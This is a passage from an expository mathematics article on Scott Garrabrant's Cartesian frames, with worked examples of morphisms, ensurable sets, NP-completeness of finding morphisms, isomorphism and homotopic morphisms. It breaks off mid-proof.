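# Morphisms, biextensional equivalence and collapse of Cartesian frames

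## What a Cartesian frame is

A Cartesian frame is a table that mathematically models an agent facing a choice. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is a way its environment can be, and each cell holds the world that results from that option and that environment.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames in twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum between 22 October and 11 November 2020. The first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, presents a frame as a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, laid over a third-person list of everything that could happen. In September 2021, *Cartesian Frames*, by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, set out part of the theory for philosophers.

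Garrabrant was dissatisfied with models that fix the boundary between agent and environment in advance. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which is separate from its environment much as the soul is separate from matter in Descartes. Real agents are part of the world they act on. A Cartesian frame keeps the sharp boundary but treats it as one possible way to divide up a set of worlds, which is why it is called a "frame". "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, though Garrabrant also had in mind the Cartesian product A × E, the set of all pairs of an option and an environment.

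### Four worlds in one table

Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) begin with an example in which an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella (u) or not (n), without knowing whether it rains (r) or is sunny (s). The four possible worlds are ur, us, nr and ns.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

A possible world is a complete outcome at some chosen level of detail. The world ur contains an umbrella and rain, but doesn't specify the umbrella's colour. Someone interested only in whether the agent gets wet could use two worlds, "wet" and "dry", and would then write "dry" in three of the four cells. We choose the set of worlds first, then fill each cell of the table with a world from that set.

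In general, let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function that takes an element a of A and an element e of E to a world a·e in W. The elements of A are the agent options, the elements of E are the environments, and · is the evaluation function. (Garrabrant calls a single row a "possible agent" and a single column a "possible environment".) Here A = {u, n}, E = {r, s}, and u·r = ur. The sets may be infinite or empty, and different cells may hold the same world.

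Each column of the table is a function from the agent's options to worlds. Column r takes u to ur and n to nr, so it specifies what would happen for each option. Garrabrant therefore reads the environment as the agent's uncertainty about what game it is playing, or about how the world depends on its behaviour. Each row is also a function, from environments to worlds.

The worlds that appear somewhere in the table make up the image of the frame:

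Image(C) = {w ∈ W : w = a·e for some a ∈ A and some e ∈ E}.

The image of the umbrella frame is all of W. If we add to W a fifth world m, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and leave the table unchanged, the table becomes a frame over five worlds whose image contains only four of them. If we then add a third column with m in both rows, the image is again all of W, though the agent has no control over whether m occurs.

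Garrabrant avoids calling the elements of A "actions" and prefers to think of them as ways the agent can choose to be. The reason becomes clearer if the agent sees the weather before deciding. The worlds and the columns stay the same, but there are now four rows:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u if and only if r** | ur | ns |
| **u if and only if s** | nr | us |

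The two new options are policies, rules for what to do in each kind of weather. One can take u and n as basic and construct the other two options from them, or equally start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and construct u and n. In the second description, always carrying an umbrella becomes the complicated policy of matching if it rains and mismatching if it is sunny. Garrabrant declines to choose between these descriptions, and there are no grounds for choosing in the table, where all four rows have the same standing.

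Rows and columns also have the same standing as each other. Transposing the table of C = (A, E, ·) gives another frame, the dual C* = (E, A, ⋆), with e⋆a = a·e. The dual of the first umbrella table is:

| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | ur | nr |
| **s** | us | ns |

The weather now takes the place of the agent, and the umbrella belongs to the environment. Transposing twice restores the original frame, so (C*)* = C. This is an odd way to describe weather, because nobody supposes that rain is a decision, and the "could" in "I could take an umbrella" seems different from the "could" in "it could rain". The formalism treats them the same, but this halves the work of proof, because any theorem about the rows of every frame yields a corresponding theorem about the columns by transposition.

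### What the table leaves out

A frame describes which acts there are and what each would lead to. The umbrella table, for example, doesn't include how likely rain is or how much the agent minds getting wet, which a decision theorist would ask about. Garrabrant and colleagues place frames one step before the usual questions of decision theory, which takes a set of acts as given and evaluates them.

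Preferences are easy to add to a frame. A utility function assigns a number to each world, and replacing every world in the table with its number turns the frame into an ordinary decision matrix. With two utility functions, one for the rows and one for the columns, each cell holds a pair of numbers and the result is the normal form of a two-player game. Probabilities are harder to add, and in 2021 Garrabrant and colleagues still listed a probability measure over environments as future work. Without one, the framework cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

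Because the tables contain no probabilities or utilities, we can compare their cells only by whether they hold the same world. A column for a one-in-a-million event counts as much as a column for a likely one, and two outcomes that the agent finds almost equally good still count as different.

The table also has no order of moves. Garrabrant illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the sum is 12 and the proposer can offer 6 or 3. A refusal leaves both with nothing. Written as a table from the responder's side, with the proposer's share first in each cell, the game looks like this:

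| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **accept either** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **accept only 6** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **accept only 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **refuse either** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The responder moves second, but the table does not include the order of moves. Each column has two possible entries, and the four rows are the four ways of picking one entry from each column. The same pattern occurs in the table for the agent who sees the weather first, but not in the table for the agent who does not. Much of Garrabrant's project consists of inferring facts about timing and information from patterns like this.

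The framework assumes that the agent really can choose any of its rows. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this with Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. They do not address how a physical system comes to have this power. If physics is deterministic, only one cell of the table ever occurs, and a frame does not explain in what sense the others were possible.

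### An older mathematical object

Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, as Garrabrant says from the outset. According to Barr's *The Chu Construction*, Michael Barr was looking in the mid-1970s for categories that are their own mirror image, and noticed that textbooks on topological vector spaces used "pairs", each consisting of two vector spaces and a rule that assigns a complex number to each combination of a vector from one and a vector from the other. Such a pair is in effect a very large table of numbers, and exchanging the two spaces transposes it. Barr saw that the construction did not depend on any special property of vector spaces, and asked a master's student, Po-Hsiang Chu, to check the general version. Chu's thesis dates from 1978. Barr later traced the pairs to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945.

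For plain sets, *Preface* (de Paiva and Pratt, 2006) defines a Chu space over a set K as two sets A and X and a function from A × X to K. If K contains only 0 and 1, the Chu space is an ordinary yes-or-no relation between A and X. A Cartesian frame is a Chu space in which K is a set of possible worlds.

Others had interpreted the object before Garrabrant did. Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, treated it as a game, with strategies, "co-strategies" and an evaluation bracket that combines them. According to de Paiva and Pratt, Pratt proposed in 1995 to read the rows as body, the columns as mind and the matrix as their interaction, in answer to Descartes' problem of how mind and body could affect each other. Two years later, Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman independently rediscovered Chu spaces in a theory of how information flows through a system.

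Whatever holds for Chu spaces also holds for Cartesian frames, so the mathematics of frames is well established. Garrabrant contributed the interpretation in terms of agency and the questions that follow from it. Whether we can learn anything about agents from a theorem about tables depends on that interpretation and has to be argued case by case.

### Many tables for the same worlds

The first umbrella table is only one way to divide its four worlds between an agent and an environment. Garrabrant also considers a powerless bystander, who has one option and for whom both the weather and the umbrella belong to the environment:

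| | ur | nr | us | ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ur | nr | us | ns |

Transposing this row gives a column, the frame of an agent that controls the umbrella and the weather alike. It has four options and a single environment. There is also a second two-by-two table, whose agent settles only whether the umbrella matches the weather:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **match** | ur | ns |
| **mismatch** | nr | us |

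These frames all have the same image, meaning that the same worlds can occur in each, but they differ in what the agent can ensure. The agent of the original table can ensure that it has an umbrella, whatever the weather. The matching agent cannot ensure this, but it can ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one. The bystander can ensure only what was going to happen anyway.

None of these divisions is the only correct one, and which frame to use depends on whose options we are considering. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, which for some purposes is a single agent. For other purposes, the agent is the sales department, and the finance department's choices are part of the environment. The agent can also be smaller than a department, such as a personal assistant.

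Reordering a table's columns or relabelling its rows 1 and 2, however, changes nothing of substance. A less obvious case is splitting the option u into "carry the black umbrella" and "carry the blue umbrella" while keeping the same four worlds. The table now has three rows, two of them with identical entries. Despite the extra row, the agent can't bring about anything it couldn't before, and Garrabrant and colleagues hold that the two identical rows are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. If the worlds did specify the umbrella's colour, the two rows would have different entries and the extra option would be a real one.

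A definition of "the same division" therefore must not depend on labels or repetition, but must preserve everything that affects which worlds the agent can bring about. Garrabrant's definition uses pairs of maps between tables, called morphisms, and merges repeated rows and columns. In category theory, a category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, where any arrow from X to Y can be composed with any arrow from Y to Z to give an arrow from X to Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. The frames over a fixed set W form a category, written Chu(W), whose arrows are the morphisms.

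## A driver with a new road: morphisms between frames

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce morphisms through a driver who has to pick a route before she knows the weather. The seaside road is fast and has a good view when it is sunny. Cloud hides the view, and rain hides the view and also makes her late. The highway is fast in any weather. Each cell holds a number for how much she likes the result, so a "world" here is just a level of satisfaction. Call this frame C:

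| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a road through the countryside that has a nice view, is as fast as the highway and doesn't depend on the weather. With this road added, her situation is the frame D:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

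Both are frames over W = {1, 5, 6, 7}, although world 6 never occurs in C. D is C with a row added. A morphism expresses this kind of relation without relying on the names of rows and columns, and it can also relate two tables when neither is part of the other.

### One map forward, one map back

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions g: A → B and h: F → E such that

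a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

So g takes options of C to options of D, and h takes environments of D to environments of C. Garrabrant and colleagues call the equation the adjointness condition. Mathematicians who work on Chu spaces usually call the pair (g, h) a Chu transform, as in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024).

To see why the two maps run in opposite directions, suppose the driver still plans with C but is really in D. She chooses an option a from her own table, and the weather turns out to be f. To find out what happens, we use g to get the row of D that her choice amounts to. The map h gives the column of her own table that stands for this weather, which lets us find what she expected. The equation requires what happens and what she expected to be the same world.

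Two forward maps would give too weak a condition. Suppose we add a fourth column to D, "landslide", with a 1 in every row. With a forward map on columns, we could send C's rain, cloud and sun to the same columns in D, and every equation would hold because we would never check the landslide column. But the driver of C can count on a 5 by taking the highway, and she no longer can once landslides are possible. The backward map must send every column of D to a column of C. It would have to send landslide to a column with a 1 in both rows, and C has none, so there is no morphism from C to the table with landslides.

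For the original D, the obvious choice is to let g and h send every label to itself. Call this the same-name morphism. There is also a less obvious one, the all-highway morphism, in which g sends both rows of C to the highway and h sends all three kinds of weather to cloud. Each has six equations to satisfy, one for every option of C and environment of D:

| a | f | same-name: a·f in C | same-name: a⋆f in D | all-highway: a·cloud in C | all-highway: highway⋆f in D |
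|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | rain | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| seaside | cloud | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| seaside | sun | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| highway | rain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| highway | cloud | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| highway | sun | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

There are no other morphisms. The map g sends each of two rows to one of three, which gives 3² = 9 choices, and h sends each of three columns to one of three, which gives 3³ = 27, so there are 243 pairs of maps. By the equation, every world in row g(a) of D must occur in row a of C, which rules out most of them. The highway row of C contains only 5, so g must send the highway to the highway. The seaside row of C contains no 6, so g cannot send the seaside road to the country road. This leaves two choices of g.

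If g sends the seaside road to itself, then h(rain) must be a column of C with 1 above 5, and the only such column is rain. Likewise, h(cloud) must be cloud and h(sun) must be sun. If g sends the seaside road to the highway, then h must send every kind of weather to a column with 5 above 5, and the only such column is cloud. So exactly two of the 243 pairs are morphisms.

In both cases, g determined h because C has no two identical columns. If (g, h) and (g, h′) are both morphisms, then a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = a·h′(f) for every a, so h(f) and h′(f) have the same entries and must be the same column. By the same argument on rows, h determines g if D has no duplicate rows. *Bifinite Chu Spaces* (2009) states more generally that each map determines the other in tables with neither kind of duplicate. We therefore can't combine the forward map of the same-name morphism with the backward map of the all-highway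 one into a morphism, so in the next example's terminology the two are not homotopic.

The all-highway morphism exists only because C has a column of 5s and D has a row of 5s. Whenever the same world fills a whole column of one frame and a whole row of another, there is a morphism of this kind from the first frame to the second, however different the frames are otherwise. The all-highway morphism also depends on the fact that we recorded only the driver's satisfaction. If the worlds specified which road she took, the cloudy seaside and the cloudy highway would be different worlds, and only the same-name morphism would remain.

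In the other direction, from D to C, none of the 2³ · 27 = 216 pairs of maps is a morphism. A morphism would have to send the country road to a row of C that contains only 6s, and C has no such row.

### Composing morphisms

Suppose (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C to D and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame P = (X, Y, ⋄). Their composite is

(g₁, h₁) ∘ (g₀, h₀) = (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁).

The order of the backward maps is reversed, because an environment of P has to pass through D on its way to C. To prove that the composite is a morphism from C to P, take any a in A and any y in Y. Then

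a·h₀(h₁(y)) = g₀(a)⋆h₁(y) = g₁(g₀(a))⋄y.

The first equality is the condition on (g₀, h₀) applied to a and the environment h₁(y) of D. The second is the condition on (g₁, h₁) applied to the option g₀(a) of D and to y. Together they show that the two ends of the chain are equal, which is the condition on the composite.

Every frame C also has an identity morphism (id_A, id_E), which maps every row and column to itself. Its condition, a·e = a·e, holds trivially, and composing with it changes nothing. Composition is associative because composition of ordinary functions is, so Chu(W) is a category.

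The driver's frames give an example of composition. One morphism from C to itself sends both roads to the highway and all weather to cloud. If we follow it with the same-name morphism from C to D, the forward maps take both roads to the highway, and the backward maps take any weather first to itself and then to cloud. The result is the all-highway morphism from C to D, which is therefore the same-name morphism preceded by a decision within C to stick to the highway.

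Transposing both tables reverses a morphism. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C*, because the two conditions are the same equation with its sides swapped. So proof by transposition also works for morphisms, with C and D exchanged.

### Playing another agent's game

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the second post in the series, Garrabrant suggests two ways to understand a morphism. One is as an interface that lets the agent of C play the game of D.

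A morphism from C to D defines a table with one row for each row of C and one column for each column of D. The cell for a and f holds a·h(f), which equals g(a)⋆f, so we can fill in the table from either frame. Row a of the table is row g(a) of D, and column f is column h(f) of C. For the same-name morphism, the table is a copy of C. For the all-highway morphism, it has two rows and three columns, with 5 in every cell.

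Any morphism (g, h) from C to D factors through this table as the morphism (id_A, h) from C to the table, followed by the morphism (g, id_F) from the table to D. The first replaces the environment and keeps the agent, and the second does the reverse.

Garrabrant describes the agent of C as playing D's game while still thinking that it is playing its own. This can mean playing only a small and uninteresting part of D's game, as the all-highway morphism shows. The driver believes that the day is cloudy and that she is choosing between two roads, each worth 5 to her. Whichever she chooses, her car takes the highway and she gets the 5 she expected. The interface preserves the resulting world, but it need not preserve the difference between her options or anything she believes about the weather.

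Garrabrant remarks that two large frames chosen at random typically have no morphism between them. The two maps must satisfy an equation for every cell of the shared table, and the number of cells grows much faster than the number of rows and columns.

### What the stronger agent can ensure

The other reading is a comparison of strength. If there is a morphism from C to D, Garrabrant says that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The simplest case is a morphism whose two maps both send different things to different things. Up to renaming, D then has all of C's rows and possibly more, and its columns are all columns of C, possibly with some missing. D's agent has more to choose from and fewer circumstances to worry about. (If one of the maps sends two things to the same place, we can make copies of the row or column concerned until the map no longer does so, and the same description applies.)

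We can make part of this precise with a notion that Garrabrant's slides define for single frames. An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if one of its rows lies entirely inside S:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a in A such that a·e ∈ S for every e in E}.

If the agent can ensure S, it can also ensure any set that contains S, because the same row works. In the driver's frame C, the highway ensures {5}. The seaside road ensures {1, 5, 7}, but that set contains 5, so it adds nothing. So C's agent can ensure exactly the sets that contain 5, which are eight of the sixteen subsets of W. The country road ensures {6}, so D's agent can ensure every set that contains 5 or 6, twelve in all.

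The general theorem is that if there is a morphism from C to D, then Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D). For the proof, let (g, h) be the morphism and let S be a set that C's agent can ensure, using the row a. Consider the row g(a) of D. For any environment f in F,

g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) ∈ S,

because h(f) is one of C's environments and a gives a world in S in all of them. So the row g(a) lies inside S, and D's agent can ensure S by choosing it.

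The proof also gives D's agent a method, which is to work out what C's agent would choose and apply g to that choice. Garrabrant compares this to strategy-stealing, a game theory argument in which one player does at least as well as another by borrowing that player's strategy.

A neater proof uses composition. Given a set S, take the frame with a single option and one column for each world in S, with each cell holding its column's world. This frame represents a powerless bystander who is promised that the world will be in S. A morphism from it to C selects a row a of C and sends each environment e of C to a world in S, and the morphism condition requires that world to be a·e. Such a morphism therefore exists exactly when C has a row whose worlds are all in S, meaning that C's agent can ensure S. If there is also a morphism from C to D, composing the two gives a morphism from the bystander's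 frame to D, so D's agent can ensure S too. Garrabrant later defined ensurable sets by the existence of a morphism from the bystander's frame.

An agent can prevent S if it can ensure that the world is outside S, and it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S. The theorem applies to S and to its complement, so D's agent controls every set that C's agent controls. In C the driver controls nothing. She can guarantee a 5, but she can't guarantee avoiding one, because the seaside road may also give her a 5. With the country road she can also avoid a 5, and she controls the eight sets that contain exactly one of 5 and 6.

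Ensurability has the logical form "there is a row such that for every column ...", and the proof works because a morphism takes rows forward and columns back. For tables of yes-or-no entries, the logician Johan van Benthem worked out which statements every such map preserves, and called them flow formulas. Ensurability is one of the simplest. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* builds on his result.

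The converse of the theorem is false, so the existence of a morphism tells us more than a comparison of ensurable sets does. Take the umbrella table, with rows (ur, us) and (nr, ns), and compare it with a world in which the weather responds to the umbrella:

| | rains only on umbrellas | rains only without umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | ns | nr |

Each row contains the same two worlds as before, so the agent can ensure exactly the same sets in both frames. A morphism between the frames would have to send u to u and n to n, since the two rows have no worlds in common, and a column of one frame would then have to equal a column of the other. The umbrella table has the columns (ur, nr) and (us, ns), and the new table has (ur, ns) and (us, nr), so there is no morphism in either direction. The ensurable sets depend only on which worlds each row contains, but a morphism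 must also preserve what would have happened in the same environment if the agent had chosen differently.

### Ruling out some weather

The country road strengthened the driver by adding a row. To see what fewer columns do, suppose that a reliable forecast rules out rain. This leaves C without its first column:

| | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 |

There is a morphism from C to this frame in which g maps each road to itself and h sends cloud and sun to the columns of the same name in C. No column goes to rain, which is allowed because h doesn't have to reach every column of C. By the strength reading, the driver with the forecast is at least as strong as the driver without it.

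With the forecast, the seaside road is at least as good as the highway in any weather and better in sunshine, so the driver no longer has a reason to hesitate. But she can ensure the same sets as before. She could already guarantee a 5, and she still cannot guarantee a 7. There is also a morphism back to C, which sends both roads to the highway and all weather to cloud. Two frames can each be at least as strong as the other without being equivalent. The example of a joint decision will show how this affects the strength reading.

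If the forecast rules out cloud as well, only the column for sun remains, with a 7 for the seaside road and a 5 for the highway. The driver can then ensure {7}. C's agent cannot, so by the theorem there is no morphism from this frame back to C.

The same argument shows that some frames are not comparable. The driver who knows that it will be sunny can ensure {7} but not {6}, and the driver of D can ensure {6} but not {7}, so there is no morphism between their frames in either direction. Garrabrant gives a similar example, in which a student has decided not to cheat on a test. Her frame from yesterday, when cheating was still an option, has one more row than her current frame. If she knew that her teacher was demanding, her frame would have one column fewer than it does now. Both of these frames are at least as strong as her current one, but neither is at least as strong as the other.

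The word "strong" can also mislead, because a stronger agent may be worse off. If we remove sun from C instead of rain, there is still a morphism from C to the smaller frame, so the driver is at least as strong as before, but she can no longer get a 7. Garrabrant points out that the environments an agent no longer has to face may have been good ones, and that the stronger agent is sure to be better off only in a zero-sum game, where the environment is in effect an opponent who wants the opposite. The comparison concerns what an agent can guarantee against every column, so it may matter little to an agent who cares about likely outcomes.

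### How hard it is to find a morphism

We found the morphisms from C to D by eliminating most of the 243 candidates. The number of candidates grows exponentially as the tables get larger. Garrabrant wrote in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* that he knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. It is NP-complete if we can also translate every problem in NP into it quickly. A quick method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for solving all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

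The conjecture is true for finite frames written out as tables. The problem is in NP because, given g and h, we only have to check one equation for each pair of an option of C and an environment of D. To finish the proof, we have to translate a known NP-complete problem into the search for a morphism.

A suitable problem is exact cover by three-element sets. The input is a set X with 3k elements and a list of three-element subsets of X, called triples. The question is whether we can choose k triples from the list so that every element of X lies in exactly one of them. Computer scientists often start from this problem. For example, Gower and Wilkerson used it to show that the crossword puzzle Crozzle is hard, as Kuhn and Binkley (1997) recount in *Crozzle, An NP-Complete Problem*.

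Given such an input, we build two frames over the worlds 0 and 1. In the frame C, the agent chooses a row, which is one of the 3k elements of X, and the environment chooses a column, which is one of the triples on the list. The world is 1 if the element belongs to the triple and 0 if it does not. In the frame D, the agent and the environment each choose a number from 1 to k, and the world is 1 if the numbers agree and 0 if they do not, so the table of D is the k × k identity matrix.

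A morphism from C to D consists of a map g that assigns a number to each element and a map h that assigns a triple to each number. The condition is that for every element x and every number j,

x belongs to the triple h(j) exactly when g(x) = j.

Suppose such a morphism exists. Each element x has exactly one number g(x), so it belongs to exactly one of the triples h(1), ..., h(k). These k triples are therefore an exact cover. Conversely, suppose an exact cover exists. Number its triples from 1 to k, let h(j) be triple j, and let g(x) be the number of the only triple that contains x. The condition then holds, so (g, h) is a morphism. Thus a morphism exists exactly when an exact cover does. Writing down the two tables takes polynomial time, which completes the proof.

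Here is a case with k = 2. Let X = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and let the list contain the triples 123, 345 and 456. The frames are:

| C | 123 | 345 | 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| D | first | second |
|---|---|---|
| **first** | 1 | 0 |
| **second** | 0 | 1 |

Let h send "first" to 123 and "second" to 456. If we keep only these two columns of C, the rows for elements 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 0), the first row of D, and the rows for 4, 5 and 6 become (0, 1), the second. So g must send 1, 2 and 3 to the first row and 4, 5 and 6 to the second. If we try 123 and 345 instead, the row for element 3 becomes (1, 1), because it lies in both triples, and the row for element 6 becomes (0, 0), because it lies in neither. D has no such rows, so no g works. Of the 2⁶ · 3² = 576 pairs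 of maps, only two are morphisms, the one that sends "first" to 123 and "second" to 456, and the one that exchanges "first" and "second". If we replace the triple 456 by 256, any two triples on the list overlap, so there is no exact cover and no morphism.

The construction uses only two worlds, so limiting the number of worlds doesn't make the problem easier unless there is just one, in which case every pair of maps is a morphism. The difficulty lies in choosing the two maps together. Once we have g, we can find h by looking up, for each column f of D, a column of C whose entry in each row a is g(a)⋆f. For the driver, this means trying nine choices of g instead of 243 pairs. This method is fast when C has few rows. By symmetry, we can choose h first, which is fast when D has few columns. The problem can therefore be hard only when C has many rows and D has many columns.

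Garrabrant's conjecture appears to have no published proof stated for Cartesian frames or Chu spaces, but an older result about crosswords implies it. The table with C's rows and D's columns that we built for the interface reading is a crossword without black squares. Its "across" words must come from the list of D's rows and its "down" words from the list of C's columns, and any way of filling in the grid gives a morphism. *On Computer Integrated Rationalized Crossword Puzzle Manufacturing* (Engel, Holzer and colleagues, 2012) reports that Garey and Johnson's 1979 handbook of NP-complete problems already lists filling a crossword from a set of words, and credits the result to a private communication from Lewis and Papadimitriou. The handbook's entry adds that the problem stays NP-complete for square grids with no black squares. If the same list of words serves for both directions, filling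 such a grid amounts to finding a morphism from a frame to its own dual, so the conjecture holds even for this special case.

Other crossword results settle the matter less directly. Engel and colleagues give a new proof for realistic puzzles, but it relies on the arrangement of the squares that hold the clues. *The complexity of some regex crossword problems* (Fenner, 2014) studies full rectangular grids in which every row must match one pattern and every column another. This problem is also NP-complete, but a short pattern can describe too many words to list, whereas a frame has to list all its rows and columns.

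Hirth, Stumme and colleagues (2023) show in *Ordinal Motifs in Lattices* that a related problem about maps between tables is also hard. For yes-or-no tables of objects and attributes, they prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether the objects of one table can be mapped onto those of another in a way that respects certain sets of objects defined by shared attributes. Their proof is a reduction from the problem of finding one graph inside another.

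Barton, Coskey and Ellis (2023), in *Tukey morphisms between finite relations*, study pairs of maps that run in opposite directions, like ours, but satisfy an implication instead of an equation. In the construction above, the implication would require x to belong to h(j) if g(x) = j, but x could also belong to other chosen triples. The chosen triples would then have to cover X, but they could overlap. Barton and colleagues prove a general result: whether a map from an n × n identity table exists depends only on whether n sets are enough for a cover. They don't discuss computational complexity, but finding a cover of limited size is a standard NP-complete problem, so the problem remains hard under the looser condition. They searched for maps by computer, using several theorems to shorten the search. Tables with up to five rows and columns took a few minutes, and allowing a sixth raised the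 time to 30 hours.

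## A matching game: isomorphism and homotopic morphisms

In one of the frames from the exact cover construction, the agent and the environment each choose a number, and the world depends only on whether the numbers agree. With two numbers, this is a simple coin game. The agent and the environment each lay down a coin, showing heads or tails. The world is w₁ if the coins match and w₀ if they don't:

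| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | w₁ | w₀ |
| **tails** | w₀ | w₁ |

Call this frame M. Its morphisms to itself are few enough to list.

### Two morphisms out of sixteen

There are four functions from {heads, tails} to itself: the identity, the swap, and the two constant functions "always heads" and "always tails". The forward map g and the backward map h can each be any of these, so there are 4 · 4 = 16 pairs. A pair is a morphism if a·h(f) = g(a)·f for all four combinations of an option a and an environment f.

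We can check all the pairs at once by comparing both sides of the equation with the original cell a·f. The two cells in any row or column of M hold different worlds, so a·h(f) differs from a·f exactly when h changes f. Likewise, g(a)·f differs from a·f exactly when g changes a. Since there are only two worlds, the equation holds if g changes a and h changes f, or if neither happens, and it fails if only one of them happens. This table counts how many of the four equations hold for each pair:

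| | h = identity | h = swap | h = always heads | h = always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **g = identity** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **g = swap** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **g = always heads** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **g = always tails** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only two pairs satisfy all four. One is the identity morphism. The other swaps both the rows and the columns. This amounts to turning over both coins, which doesn't affect whether they match.

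With n options on each side, the condition is that a = h(f) exactly when g(a) = f. Putting f = g(a) gives h(g(a)) = a, and putting a = h(f) gives g(h(f)) = f, so h must be the inverse of g. The morphisms from the n × n matching frame to itself are therefore the n! permutations of the options, each paired with its inverse. For example, if g sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, then h sends 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3. We can't see this reversal in the coin game because the swap is its own inverse.

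### Isomorphism

A morphism (g, h) from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is an isomorphism if g and h are both bijections, meaning that each matches the elements of its two sets one-to-one, with none left over. If there is an isomorphism from C to D, the frames are isomorphic, written C ≅ D. Both morphisms from M to itself are isomorphisms.

A morphism is an isomorphism only if both of its maps are bijections. When the forecast ruled out rain, the driver's forward map was a bijection, but the backward map missed the rain column, so the morphism was not an isomorphism.

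In most of mathematics, an isomorphism is an arrow with an inverse, and the definition for frames agrees with this: a morphism is an isomorphism exactly when some morphism in the other direction composes with it to the identity in both orders. For one half of the proof, suppose that g and h are bijections, and take any b in B and e in E. Let a = g⁻¹(b) and f = h⁻¹(e). Then

b⋆h⁻¹(e) = g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) = g⁻¹(b)·e,

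which is the condition for (g⁻¹, h⁻¹) to be a morphism from D to C. Composing it with (g, h) in either order gives an identity morphism.

For the other half, suppose that (j, k) is a morphism from D to C and that both composites are identities. The forward maps give j(g(a)) = a for every a and g(j(b)) = b for every b, so g is a bijection. The backward maps give h(k(e)) = e for every e and k(h(f)) = f for every f, so h is a bijection too.

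It follows that ≅ is an equivalence relation. Every frame is isomorphic to itself by the identity, inverses give symmetry, and composition gives transitivity.

Manzouri (2018), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, uses the first half of the proof to reach a stronger result. Call a morphism φ cancellable if φ∘ψ₀ = φ∘ψ₁ and ψ₀∘φ = ψ₁∘φ each imply ψ₀ = ψ₁. Manzouri shows that both maps of a cancellable morphism are bijections, so every cancellable morphism is an isomorphism. This fails for topological spaces and continuous functions. Wrapping the interval [0, 1) once around a circle is continuous and cancellable, but its inverse cuts the circle open and so is not continuous.

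For finite tables, two frames are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by reordering the rows, reordering the columns and changing the labels of both. Take the game in which the agent gets w₁ when the coins differ:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | w₀ | w₁ |
| **tails** | w₁ | w₀ |

This is M with its rows exchanged, so the two games are isomorphic, with g the swap and h the identity. An agent who can match the other coin or fail to match it is in the same position whichever of the two we describe as the winning result. (If it mattered which side each coin showed, we would use four worlds instead of two. All four cells would then be different, and M would have no morphism to itself except the identity.)

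However, we can't rename the worlds. Isomorphic finite tables contain each world the same number of times, so a table with three w₁s and one w₀ is not isomorphic to a table with one w₁ and three w₀s. Repeating a row also gives a frame that is not isomorphic to the original. For example, if we split the umbrella row into identical rows for black and blue umbrellas, no bijection matches the three new rows with the original two. To treat these two frames as the same division, we need a weaker relation, which we get by first relaxing what it means for two morphisms to be equal.

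### Mixing two morphisms

Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if the pair (g₀, h₁), which combines the forward map of the first with the backward map of the second, is also a morphism.

The identity and the swap on M are not homotopic, because the pair that combines the identity on rows with the swap on columns satisfies none of the four equations in the table of sixteen pairs. Under this pair, the agent's coin would show what she chose, but she would be told the opposite of what the other coin showed, so she would expect a match exactly when the coins differed.

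The definition looks lopsided, since it mentions (g₀, h₁) and not (g₁, h₀). But if (g₀, h₁) is a morphism, then for every a in A and f in F

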